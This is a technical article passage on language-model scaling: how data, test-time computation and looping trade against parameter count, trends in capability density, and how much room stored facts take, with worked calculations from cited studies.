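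Evolution therefore looks more like the engineers' work in designing the network than like the network's reading of the first 25 trillion words. That explains some of the child's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. If a compact set of instructions can make a learner so much more efficient, engineers could in principle find one too.

### What children learn without words

Another reply is that words are a small part of a child's experience. If the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second, a commonly used figure, they send about 10^16 bits in thirty years. V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, come to about 5 × 10^14 bits. By that count, the person has had about 20 times as much data as the network.

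Raw bits are a poor measure, though, because most of what the eyes send is repetition. People blind from birth miss nearly all visual input, yet they learn to speak and reason normally from about as many words as anyone else.

Attempts to give networks something similar have not helped much so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track that combined text with pictures beat the organisers' own networks. The only entry in 2025 didn't either. However, captioned photographs leave out much of a child's experience, such as choosing what to look at, dropping things to see what happens, and hearing "cup" while holding one. This kind of experience probably matters most for the physical common sense that the 2026 networks lacked, and least for facts that people learn by reading.

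### A barrier or a higher price?

When more data is available, poor sample efficiency makes an ability more expensive to train but doesn't rule it out. The extra expense is already large. If a network the size of V4 Pro could learn as much from a billion words as it does from 25 trillion, its training would take 1/25,000 of the computation. But developers are paying for that computation, and they pay once for a network that serves millions of people. Every person has to learn from scratch, and 25,000 well-read people take in about 25 trillion words between them.

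Developers may run out of text to train on before they run out of money, the problem Kim and colleagues set out to solve. In mathematics and programming, developers can have a network generate its own exercises, because a computer can check the answers. In other fields, they can either make better use of the same data or train a larger network, which can learn more from each example.

An older forum post, *Brains and backprop*, frames the disagreement as whether human-level AI needs entirely new learning algorithms or mainly existing ones at a much larger scale. One of its examples is that people know not to drive off a cliff without ever having done so. Language models can now give the same answer because their training text describes cliffs. An example that separates the two views would now have to be a task nobody has written about.

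Hinton thinks that networks do well even at learning from a few examples. He has argued that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate, who had already been learning for twenty years, with an untrained network. The difference is much smaller, he says, when a trained language model is given the same new task. Networks start to learn from examples in the prompt after training on a few billion tokens, which is far more than a child could take in but easy for a developer to supply. If that kind of learning goes far enough, the inefficiency of training hardly matters, because training is already finished when the network is given a new task.

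It may not be enough for work that takes months to learn. A developer who wants a network to run a particular factory can't buy a thousand years of records from that factory. The network would have to learn the job from the same few months of experience as a new manager.

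## Can more training data or a longer run make up for a smaller network?

More training data and longer runs can both make up for a smaller network, up to a point. A developer can halve the size of a typical language model and keep its accuracy at predicting text by training it on about two to three times as much text. Halving the size again takes far more text, and below a certain size no amount is enough. Letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question can also make up for smaller size, mostly on problems it already has some chance of solving.

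### A formula for size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *L* is the network's prediction error, usually called the loss. To calculate it, take the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next, take minus the natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A network that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. The other terms work as follows:

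- ***E* = 1.69** is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can always know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large".
- ***A*/*N*^a, with *A* = 406.4 and a = 0.34,** is the extra error from the network's limited size. Doubling the number of parameters reduces it by 21%.
- ***B*/*D*^b, with *B* = 410.7 and b = 0.28,** is the extra error from limited training. Doubling the data reduces it by 18%.

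Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, its loss is:

- Size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083
- Data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163
- Loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A developer who wants the same loss from 35 billion parameters needs 1.7 times as much data, or 2.4 trillion tokens. The size term rises to 0.106, so the data term has to fall to 0.141.

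With unlimited data, the data term would disappear, so a network could match Chinchilla's loss with a size term as high as 0.247, the sum of Chinchilla's two terms. The size term reaches 0.247 at 2.9 billion parameters. A network with fewer parameters could never match that loss, however much text it was trained on.

Chinchilla itself is good evidence that data can replace size. It took about as much computation to train as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and still scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. (A better training procedure may account for a little of the gain.)

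### Corrected constants

The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The researchers who wrote the program confirmed this. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication made the problem worse. As a result, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute budget, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio that their two other methods recommended. The corrected constants also give about 20.

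With the corrected constants, replacing parameters with data is much harder. The table shows how much more text a smaller network would need to match Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Data needed, original constants | Data needed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 17.5 billion | 3.7 times | 21 times |
| 7 billion | 28 times | No amount is enough |
| Smallest possible | 2.9 billion parameters | 10.7 billion parameters |

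*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports constants for a different collection of web text. These agree closely with the corrected ones: a network half the size needs 2.5 times the data, and the minimum size is about 10 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter has also held up under further checks.

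A more serious problem is that the formula simply adds the two terms, which implies that extra data helps a small network exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't true. In two large collections of training runs, increasing size and data together reduced the loss more than the formula predicts. The formula was accurate when size and data were in balance, but its errors reached several percent when one was much too large for the other. The researchers, who work at Meta, raised the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

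*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b)^*k*

With *k* = 1, this is the old formula. The best values of *k* for the two collections were between 0.31 and 0.45. In one collection, the average error in predicting runs far larger than those used for fitting fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Hoffmann's original data, the new formula does little better than the old one.

The new formula still has a minimum size. With the constants for the two collections, halving Chinchilla's size would take roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as much data, and the minimum would be about 7 to 13 billion parameters. So estimates of the data needed to halve a network agree fairly well, at 1.6 to 2.6 times the original amount, while estimates of the minimum range from 3 to 13 billion parameters. The wider range for the minimum is unsurprising, because a network close to it would have an extreme imbalance between size and data, where the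 formulas are hardest to test.

Companies that train the largest models mostly use a simpler method, according to Videau and colleagues. They keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed and fit a curve that relates loss to training compute alone. The curve predicts the loss of a bigger run with the same ratio well, but it can't show how much data would replace a given number of parameters.

### What the formula implies for a network the size of the brain

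Nobody has trained a network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse on the low estimate, but the formula gives a rough idea of what it would take to match one. Suppose this large network were trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was. A network of 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, could reach the same loss with 2.8 times as much text by the original constants, or 22 times as much by the corrected ones. Either way, the smaller network would take less computation to train, because it has 1/36 as many parameters. But 22 times as much text is over 700 trillion tokens, and developers may not be able to find that much. By the corrected constants, a network with fewer than about 1.2 trillion parameters could not match the large one however much text it was trained on.

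This is an enormous extrapolation, because the brain-sized network would be 6,000 times larger than the largest one used to fit the formula. The formula also describes networks that use all their parameters for every token, whereas K3 is sparse. Still, the formula doesn't suggest that anything special happens at the size of the brain. Going from 2.8 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would reduce the loss by less than 0.02, about as much as doubling from 35 billion to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

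A small difference in loss might still mean a large difference in ability, because error on text is not a measure of intelligence. The loss counts every token equally, so guessing the wrong synonym can add as much to it as getting a digit wrong in a calculation, although only the second mistake matters. Two networks with equal loss also may not be equally easy to train further. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that small networks trained on very large amounts of text are harder to adapt to new tasks.

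### Why developers train small networks for so long

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio isn't the best choice for a model meant to be cheap to run. With enough users, the savings from running a smaller network outweigh the extra cost of training it, as Erdil argued about the models that followed GPT-4.

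At 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token in use, the Chinchilla example with the corrected constants works out like this:

- Training 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens: 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training 35 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion tokens: 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP
- Saving from the smaller network: 2 × 35 billion = 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token

The savings from running the smaller network offset its extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A service that handled 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in a little over eight months.

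Developers therefore go far past 20 tokens per parameter. By Roberts and colleagues' figures, Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 890. V4 Pro's 33 trillion training tokens come to about 670 per active parameter, but only 21 per stored parameter. It isn't clear which ratio to compare with Chinchilla's 20, since Hoffmann and colleagues did not fit their formula to sparse networks.

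### Spending more computation on each answer

A developer can also give a trained network more time to answer. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, so it can only carry out a limited number of steps if it has to answer at once. If it writes out its intermediate steps, it gets another pass through all its layers for every token and can read its earlier results. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408.

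*s1* (2025) describes a simple way to make a model do more of this. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, their program added the word "Wait", and the model carried on, often correcting a mistake. Its score on AIME24, 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems but with no extra parameters.

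Another method is to have the model try the same problem many times. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. More tries don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Something also has to pick out the right answer. A computer can do this for programs by running them and for proofs by checking them, but most other work needs a person or a second network.

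*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares a small model that used these methods on mathematics problems with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both had the same total computation, including training, so the amount the small model could use on each answer depended on how much people would use the model. If a model will write only 0.16 tokens in its lifetime for each token it trained on, most of the total goes to training, and the small model can use about 260 times its normal computation on each answer. If it will write 22 tokens for each training token, the small model can use only 16 times its normal computation.

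The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems when use was light, while the larger one was usually better on the hardest problems or when use was heavy. This suggests that extra thinking helps a network apply abilities it already has, but does much less to give it new ones. The larger model might have done better still with more training text, since the researchers increased only its size.

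*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared small models that searched through many possible solutions with large models that wrote out just one. A separate network, called a reward model, scored the steps in the small models' solutions. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, generally easier than those in AIME24.

| Model | Parameters | Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
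| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | One solution | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Search, larger budget | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | One solution | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Distilled R1 | 7 billion | Search | 95.2% | 83.3% |

A model with 3 billion parameters beat one 135 times larger on both tests. A model with 1 billion parameters beat that larger model only on the easier test, even with a larger search budget than the 3-billion-parameter model had.

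These comparisons make the small models look better than they are, though. The parameter counts leave out the reward models, some of which had 7 billion or even 72 billion parameters, more than the models they guided. The large models were also tested without search. When Qwen models of different sizes all used search on MATH-500, the one with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 31.6% to 76.4%, but the one with 72 billion improved from 83.8% to 91.8% and stayed well ahead. And the 7-billion model that nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 had learned from 800,000 worked solutions that DeepSeek produced with R1. It therefore depended on a large network for its training, as Cowley's small models of visual neurons did.

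Training can also make a small network surprisingly good at mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents VibeThinker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME problems, twice the score of SmolLM, which has 3 billion. VibeThinker's developers argue that reasoning doesn't depend mainly on size. That may be right for competition mathematics, where the problem contains most of the information needed and each answer is a number that a computer can check. Their claim also fits the comparison of V4 Flash with V4 Pro, where size mattered more for facts than for most reasoning.

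### Training for repeated tries

If a model will make many tries at each problem, its developer should arguably make it even smaller. Roberts and colleagues tested this with over 100 small networks of up to 901 million parameters. They gave each network the same amount of computation for training and the same amount for answering, so a smaller network could train on more text and make more tries.

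On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best result came from a network with 37 million parameters. The budget implies that it trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. Given 27 tries at each question, it produced the right word at least once on 49.9% of them. Among the networks trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the best had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3% with two tries. The small, heavily trained networks also scored higher on the seven other tasks. On one of these, a test of simple facts, they scored 14.6%, compared with 5.8% for the networks trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

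However, a network got credit if any of its tries was right, even if nobody could have known which one. A user who gets 27 different answers to a factual question may be no better off than before. Several of the scores were also very low. On a set of easy science questions, the winning network scored 0.14% and the other 0.07%, so the doubling means little. Roberts and colleagues plan to repeat the work with larger networks.

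### Running the same layers again

A network can also compute more without writing anything by passing its internal state through the same layers several times. Networks that do this are called looped or recurrent. Like the brain's loops of neurons, they add computation without adding connections.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured how many extra parameters a loop can replace. They trained language models that ran a block of layers one, two, four or eight times and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula to the results. Running a block *r* times had the same effect on the loss as making it *r*^0.46 times larger, so four passes were equivalent to having 1.9 times as many parameters in the block.

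In their example, a looped network with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. These figures fit a network in which about 190 million parameters were in the loop and 220 million were outside it:

- Equivalent size: 220 + 1.9 × 190 ≈ 580 million
- Computation: 220 + 4 × 190 ≈ 1 billion

Looping is useful when memory is scarce, but this evidence suggests that a developer with enough computing power would do better to train a larger network. Making up for the difference in size between K3 and the brain by looping would also take a great deal of computation. If the exponent of 0.46 still applied, a network that looped all its layers would need about 2,400 passes to act like one 36 times larger. Nobody has tested close to that many passes. *Parcae* (2026), another study of looped language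 models, found that the benefits of looping also follow a predictable formula in small networks, but it leaves open whether the formula holds in larger ones.

### Tiny networks and ARC puzzles

Looping has had its most surprising success in networks that don't use language. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples in which a hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns one grid into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can reason about something unfamiliar. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average worker hired online solves 77% of one set of the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and about 75% of the people who try a puzzle from the harder ARC-AGI-2 solve it.

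*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a network with 27 million parameters, trained on only about 1,000 examples for each type of problem. It did well on ARC puzzles, difficult Sudokus and large mazes, which the language models of the time often failed. Its developers took the idea of updating one part of the network slowly and another quickly from the brain, and described the network as a step towards "universal computation".

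Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then got better results from a simpler network a quarter of the size. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and keeps track of three things: the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of working notes in the form of numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, explains how it works:

1. The network starts with a first guess at the answer.
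2. It updates its notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes so far.
3. It uses the notes to improve the answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), as of May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21% and 1%. The puzzles may not have been exactly the same, but the small network was clearly competitive with some of the best language models of that spring. Much larger models have since come close to human scores on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by looking for the most compact description of each one.

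Later checks made these results look less like general reasoning. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that the 27-million-parameter network owed most of its success to repeated passes, and little to the brain-inspired division into slow and fast parts. For the smaller network, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports three findings:

- The network depended on a label that identified which puzzle it was working on. It learned these labels in training, so it could not simply look at a new puzzle and solve it, as a person does.
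- Much of its score came from voting. The program gave the network many versions of each puzzle, with the grid turned or the colours swapped, and chose the most common answer.
- It did most of its useful work in the first round of recursion, and the later rounds added little.

The voting also means the network needs more computation than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a recursive network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation because it runs the same parameters repeatedly, and voting multiplies this computation by the number of versions of each puzzle.

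Even so, the network did produce correct grids for nearly half the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which is remarkable for 7 million parameters. But ARC puzzles need very little knowledge. A solver has to know about shapes, symmetry, counting and a few similar ideas, and the examples supply the rest. The network can't read a sentence, and its parameters, at 16 bits each, take up only 14 megabytes. That is far less than the text of an encyclopedia, and too little to hold the knowledge needed to practise law.

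Chollet designed the puzzles as a test for general systems. A person who solves them can usually do many other things, so for people a high score is a reasonable sign of general ability. A network built and trained only for grid puzzles can score well without general ability, much as a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without it.

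## How fast is the size needed for a given ability falling, and is there a minimum?

The best-known estimate is that the number of parameters a language model needs for a given exam score fell by a factor of about 11 a year between early 2023 and early 2025. The number needed to store obscure facts has hardly fallen. Facts that can't be worked out from other facts take up storage, so a network that has to store many of them has a minimum size. That minimum is probably well below the size of the brain, and lower still for a network that can look facts up.

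### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, introduced a measure of how much ability a network has for its size, which they call capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

A network's effective size is the number of parameters a standard network, called the reference model, would need to get the same score. If a network with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12 / 4, or 3.

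The reference models that the researchers actually trained had only 5 million to 800 million parameters, and networks that small mostly do no better than guessing on exams. So the researchers worked in two steps:

1. **From size to loss.** They measured how much probability each reference model gave to the right answers, including worked reasoning that GPT-4o had written for each question. They then fitted a formula much like Hoffmann's to this loss.
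2. **From loss to score.** They used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that relates loss to exam score. The curve is flat near the score for guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

To rate any other network, they ran the steps in reverse, using its exam score to find a loss and then the loss to find a size, assuming a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

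Xiao and colleagues rated 29 open models on MMLU and four tests of logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. More recent small models, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B and the Chinese MiniCPM 3 4B, reached about 3. The highest density achieved so far doubled roughly every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That gives:

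- One year: 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 11 times
- The whole 26 months: 2^(26/3.5) ≈ 170 times

MiniCPM's 2.4-billion-parameter model, for example, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release, with about a third of the parameters.

If this trend continued, a network the size of Kimi K3 would need about 18 months of progress to match a network of 10^14 parameters trained with today's methods, and 30 months to match one of 10^15. But the densest models in the study had only a few billion parameters. The largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, was among the best performers but not the densest, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training very large networks as thoroughly as small ones. The study doesn't show that a trillion-parameter network can become denser at the same rate.

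### Reasons to doubt the trend

Exam scores can rise without any gain in ability. A model trained on the exam questions can do well by memorizing the answers. Xiao and colleagues admit that this affects their estimates and that some developers tune their models too closely to popular tests. Newer models have had more opportunity for both, which would make the trend look steeper than it is. The estimates are also prone to error where the curve flattens at the top, because a gain of one or two points there can correspond to a large increase in effective size.

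Two independent researchers have called the result suspicious, partly because it is based on comparing every model with a family of tiny in-house ones. They also ask whether the trend might only reflect developers using increasing amounts of computation on small networks.

Some of it does. The corrected scaling formula gives a rough idea of how much density a network can gain from longer training alone:

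- 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: extra loss of 0.173 + 0.032 = 0.205
- 23 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens: extra loss of 0.120 + 0.085 = 0.205

So a network of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, would have a density of 2.9 without any improvement in method. That is close to the highest densities in the first version of the study. But longer training can't explain why Llama 1's density was below 0.1, because it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the study assumes for its reference model. Better text and better methods must therefore account for much of the rise in density, unless leaked exam questions raised the later models' scores.

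The price of the cheapest model at least as good as GPT-3.5 also fell 267-fold, from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, according to Xiao and colleagues. This is consistent with a large fall in model size, but better software for running the models also contributed.

### Small networks taught by large ones

Another objection is that many small models get their ability from larger ones. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher has written, or it can try to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information than the text alone. If a sentence reads "the animal in the garden was a fox", the text shows only that "fox" came next. A teacher might give 40% to "cat", 20% to "fox" and almost nothing to "whale", from which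 the student can also learn which animals are likely to be in a garden.

If the densest small models all learned from larger ones, the trend would show how small a network can be once a large one has learned the ability. Someone would still have to train the large network first, as happened with Cowley's models of visual neurons and the small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1.

However, deliberate distillation doesn't seem to be driving the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger ones they came from, and only Gemma 2 9B, distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model, was denser than the larger model. The others, including the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2, were less dense. The researchers suspect that developers stopped training the less dense models too soon.

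Indirect distillation is harder to rule out, because developers can train on text from other companies' models without saying so. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for signs of this in models' mistakes. Unrelated models almost never give the same wrong answer to a question about an obscure fact. But when GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. The same was true of ERNIE and models from three other companies, with matches in 36% to 50% of cases. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE heavily on a mixture of other models' output, though the number of shared mistakes is small.

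### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Most research on efficiency measures the training compute needed for a given performance, not the number of parameters. The two can move in opposite directions. If a developer halves a network's parameters and keeps its score by training it on ten times as much text, training takes five times as much compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

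In their model, compute efficiency combines parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If both had improved equally (an assumption made here for illustration), each would have doubled every 16 months, and the number of parameters needed would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. It adds that most of the gain may come from better data instead of new algorithms. The highest estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. That paper draws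 a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each date.

| Estimate | What falls | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given accuracy at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a given capability | Not specified | Several, possibly 10 or more |
| MIRI | The same, including gains from later training | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
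| Tsinghua University | Parameters for a given exam score | 2023–2025 | 11 |

The top three rows differ for several reasons. Ho and colleagues cover an earlier period and leave out what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. MIRI includes this later work. Reasoning is a real advance, but it also moves some computation from training to answering, where these estimates don't count it. MIRI's line also follows the most efficient models, while Ho and colleagues fit a trend to all the models in their data. Finally, leaked questions can raise exam scores, which is less of a problem for text prediction.

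### Gains that need a lot of compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains that Ho and colleagues measured. They trained small networks with and without various improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. After adding other researchers' estimates for data and sparse experts, the total was still below 100 times, compared with Ho's 22,000.

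The missing gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. To reach an easy level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. At a harder level it needed 29 times as much, and the gap kept growing. The researchers then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly what it took to train a typical notable model in 2023:

- Switching from LSTMs to transformers: 352 times
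- Balancing size and data better: 3.7 times
- All other improvements: 2.6 times
- Together: 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400 times

This is about 2.1 times a year. It is a long extrapolation from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change the total substantially. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at large scale much lower, at 10 to 50 times, though it agrees that some improvements help only at large scale.

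The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger sparse transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always exactly twice as efficient.

This is compatible with the Densing Law, in which small models improve fastest, because a model with few parameters can still be trained with a lot of compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 50 times as much as the 2023 runs in Gundlach's calculation. The small models that have improved so quickly are among the most heavily trained for their size. If training compute stopped growing, the number of parameters needed for a given ability might also fall more slowly.

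### How much room a fact takes

Better methods can help a network reason with fewer parameters, but it still has to store facts that it can't work out, such as the year a particular museum opened. Li estimates that specifying the year takes 9 bits for an institution known only to date from between 1500 and 2025, since that leaves about 500 possible years.

Two studies that Li cites measured how many bits a parameter can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented facts and found about 2 bits per parameter, while Morris and colleagues found about 3.6. On those figures, a billion founding dates would take up:

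- At 2 bits per parameter: 9 × 10^9 / 2 = 4.5 billion parameters
- At 3.6 bits per parameter: 9 × 10^9 / 3.6 = 2.5 billion parameters

These are minimums, because the network also has to recognise each institution's name and understand the question.

A trend like the Densing Law can't continue for long with facts of this kind. No parameter can hold more bits than the computer uses to store it, which is 4 in Kimi K3, and going from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 4 is only one doubling. The measured figures also fall within the range of estimates for a synapse, 0.25 to 4.7 bits, so a larger capacity per connection doesn't seem to explain why chatbots know so much. A likelier explanation is that they fill more of their capacity with facts from text.

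In practice, a network needs to be larger than the minimum. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, and the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses.

### Testing networks on obscure facts

Li, of the company Pine AI, tested whether newer networks store facts more efficiently than older ones, using 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask when a university, bridge or sports club was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Li set the levels using six models, from one with 500 million parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the level of the smallest model that can answer it, and the hardest level is for questions that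 none of the six can answer.

Li then gave the questions to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For sparse networks, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, which supports using total parameters when comparing a network's stored knowledge with a brain's. Letting a model reason before answering added only about 2 points on average and nothing at the hardest level.

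Release date made almost no difference to the score at a fixed size. Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, that score rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If knowledge had followed the Densing Law, the score would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The measured rise is 1.6 points a year, equivalent to making the network about 1.3 times larger, or 1.8 times at the top of the interval. Some improvement is therefore possible, but much less than the factor of 11 a year that the Densing Law predicts.

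Other tests fit this pattern. On SimpleQA, another test of facts, scores at a fixed model size rose by 0.03 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that depend heavily on reasoning, they rose by 2 points a month.

Small networks may still have room for more facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a network of 7 billion parameters could store 1.5 billion founding dates, yet networks of that size fail most of Li's harder questions. The training text may mention an obscure fact too rarely for a network of that size to learn it, whereas larger networks learn more from each example. Developers also have little reason to teach a small model obscure facts such as the founding dates of provincial sports clubs. Li's result shows that knowledge per parameter hasn't risen much under the training developers use, and a company that tried to raise it might succeed. DeepSeek reported that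 V4.1 Flash matched V4 Pro's knowledge of the world with a third of the parameters, although a threefold difference is within the margin of error of Li's method.

### Estimating the size of GPT-5.5

Li also ran the calculation in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly online.

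The two researchers who doubted the Densing Law repeated Li's analysis and found two problems. Li had deducted points for wrong answers, so a model's score at a difficulty level could fall below zero. Li wrote that these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more and are wrong more often. Size therefore seemed to make less difference, so a high score seemed to require an enormous network. The researchers also found that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous, for example because two researchers share a name, or had wrong reference answers.

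| Version | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Replication | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Revised paper | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The researchers warned against relying on their own estimate of 1.5 trillion, which they saw as evidence of how much the answer depends on the scoring. But their checks upheld the finding that knowledge at a fixed size hasn't improved over time.

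Li replied that an AI agent had produced the original paper in about four days, with no outside review. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size had ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across twelve combinations of scoring rule and comparison group, and Li conceded that the method couldn't yet estimate the size of closed models reliably. In the revised paper, Li thanks the two researchers, no longer deducts points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

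The revised method still has weaknesses. It counts a refusal to answer as ignorance, so it underestimates the size of cautious models. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer versions' more frequent refusals. Li also had only two sizes of open model above a trillion parameters with which to calibrate the top of the scale.

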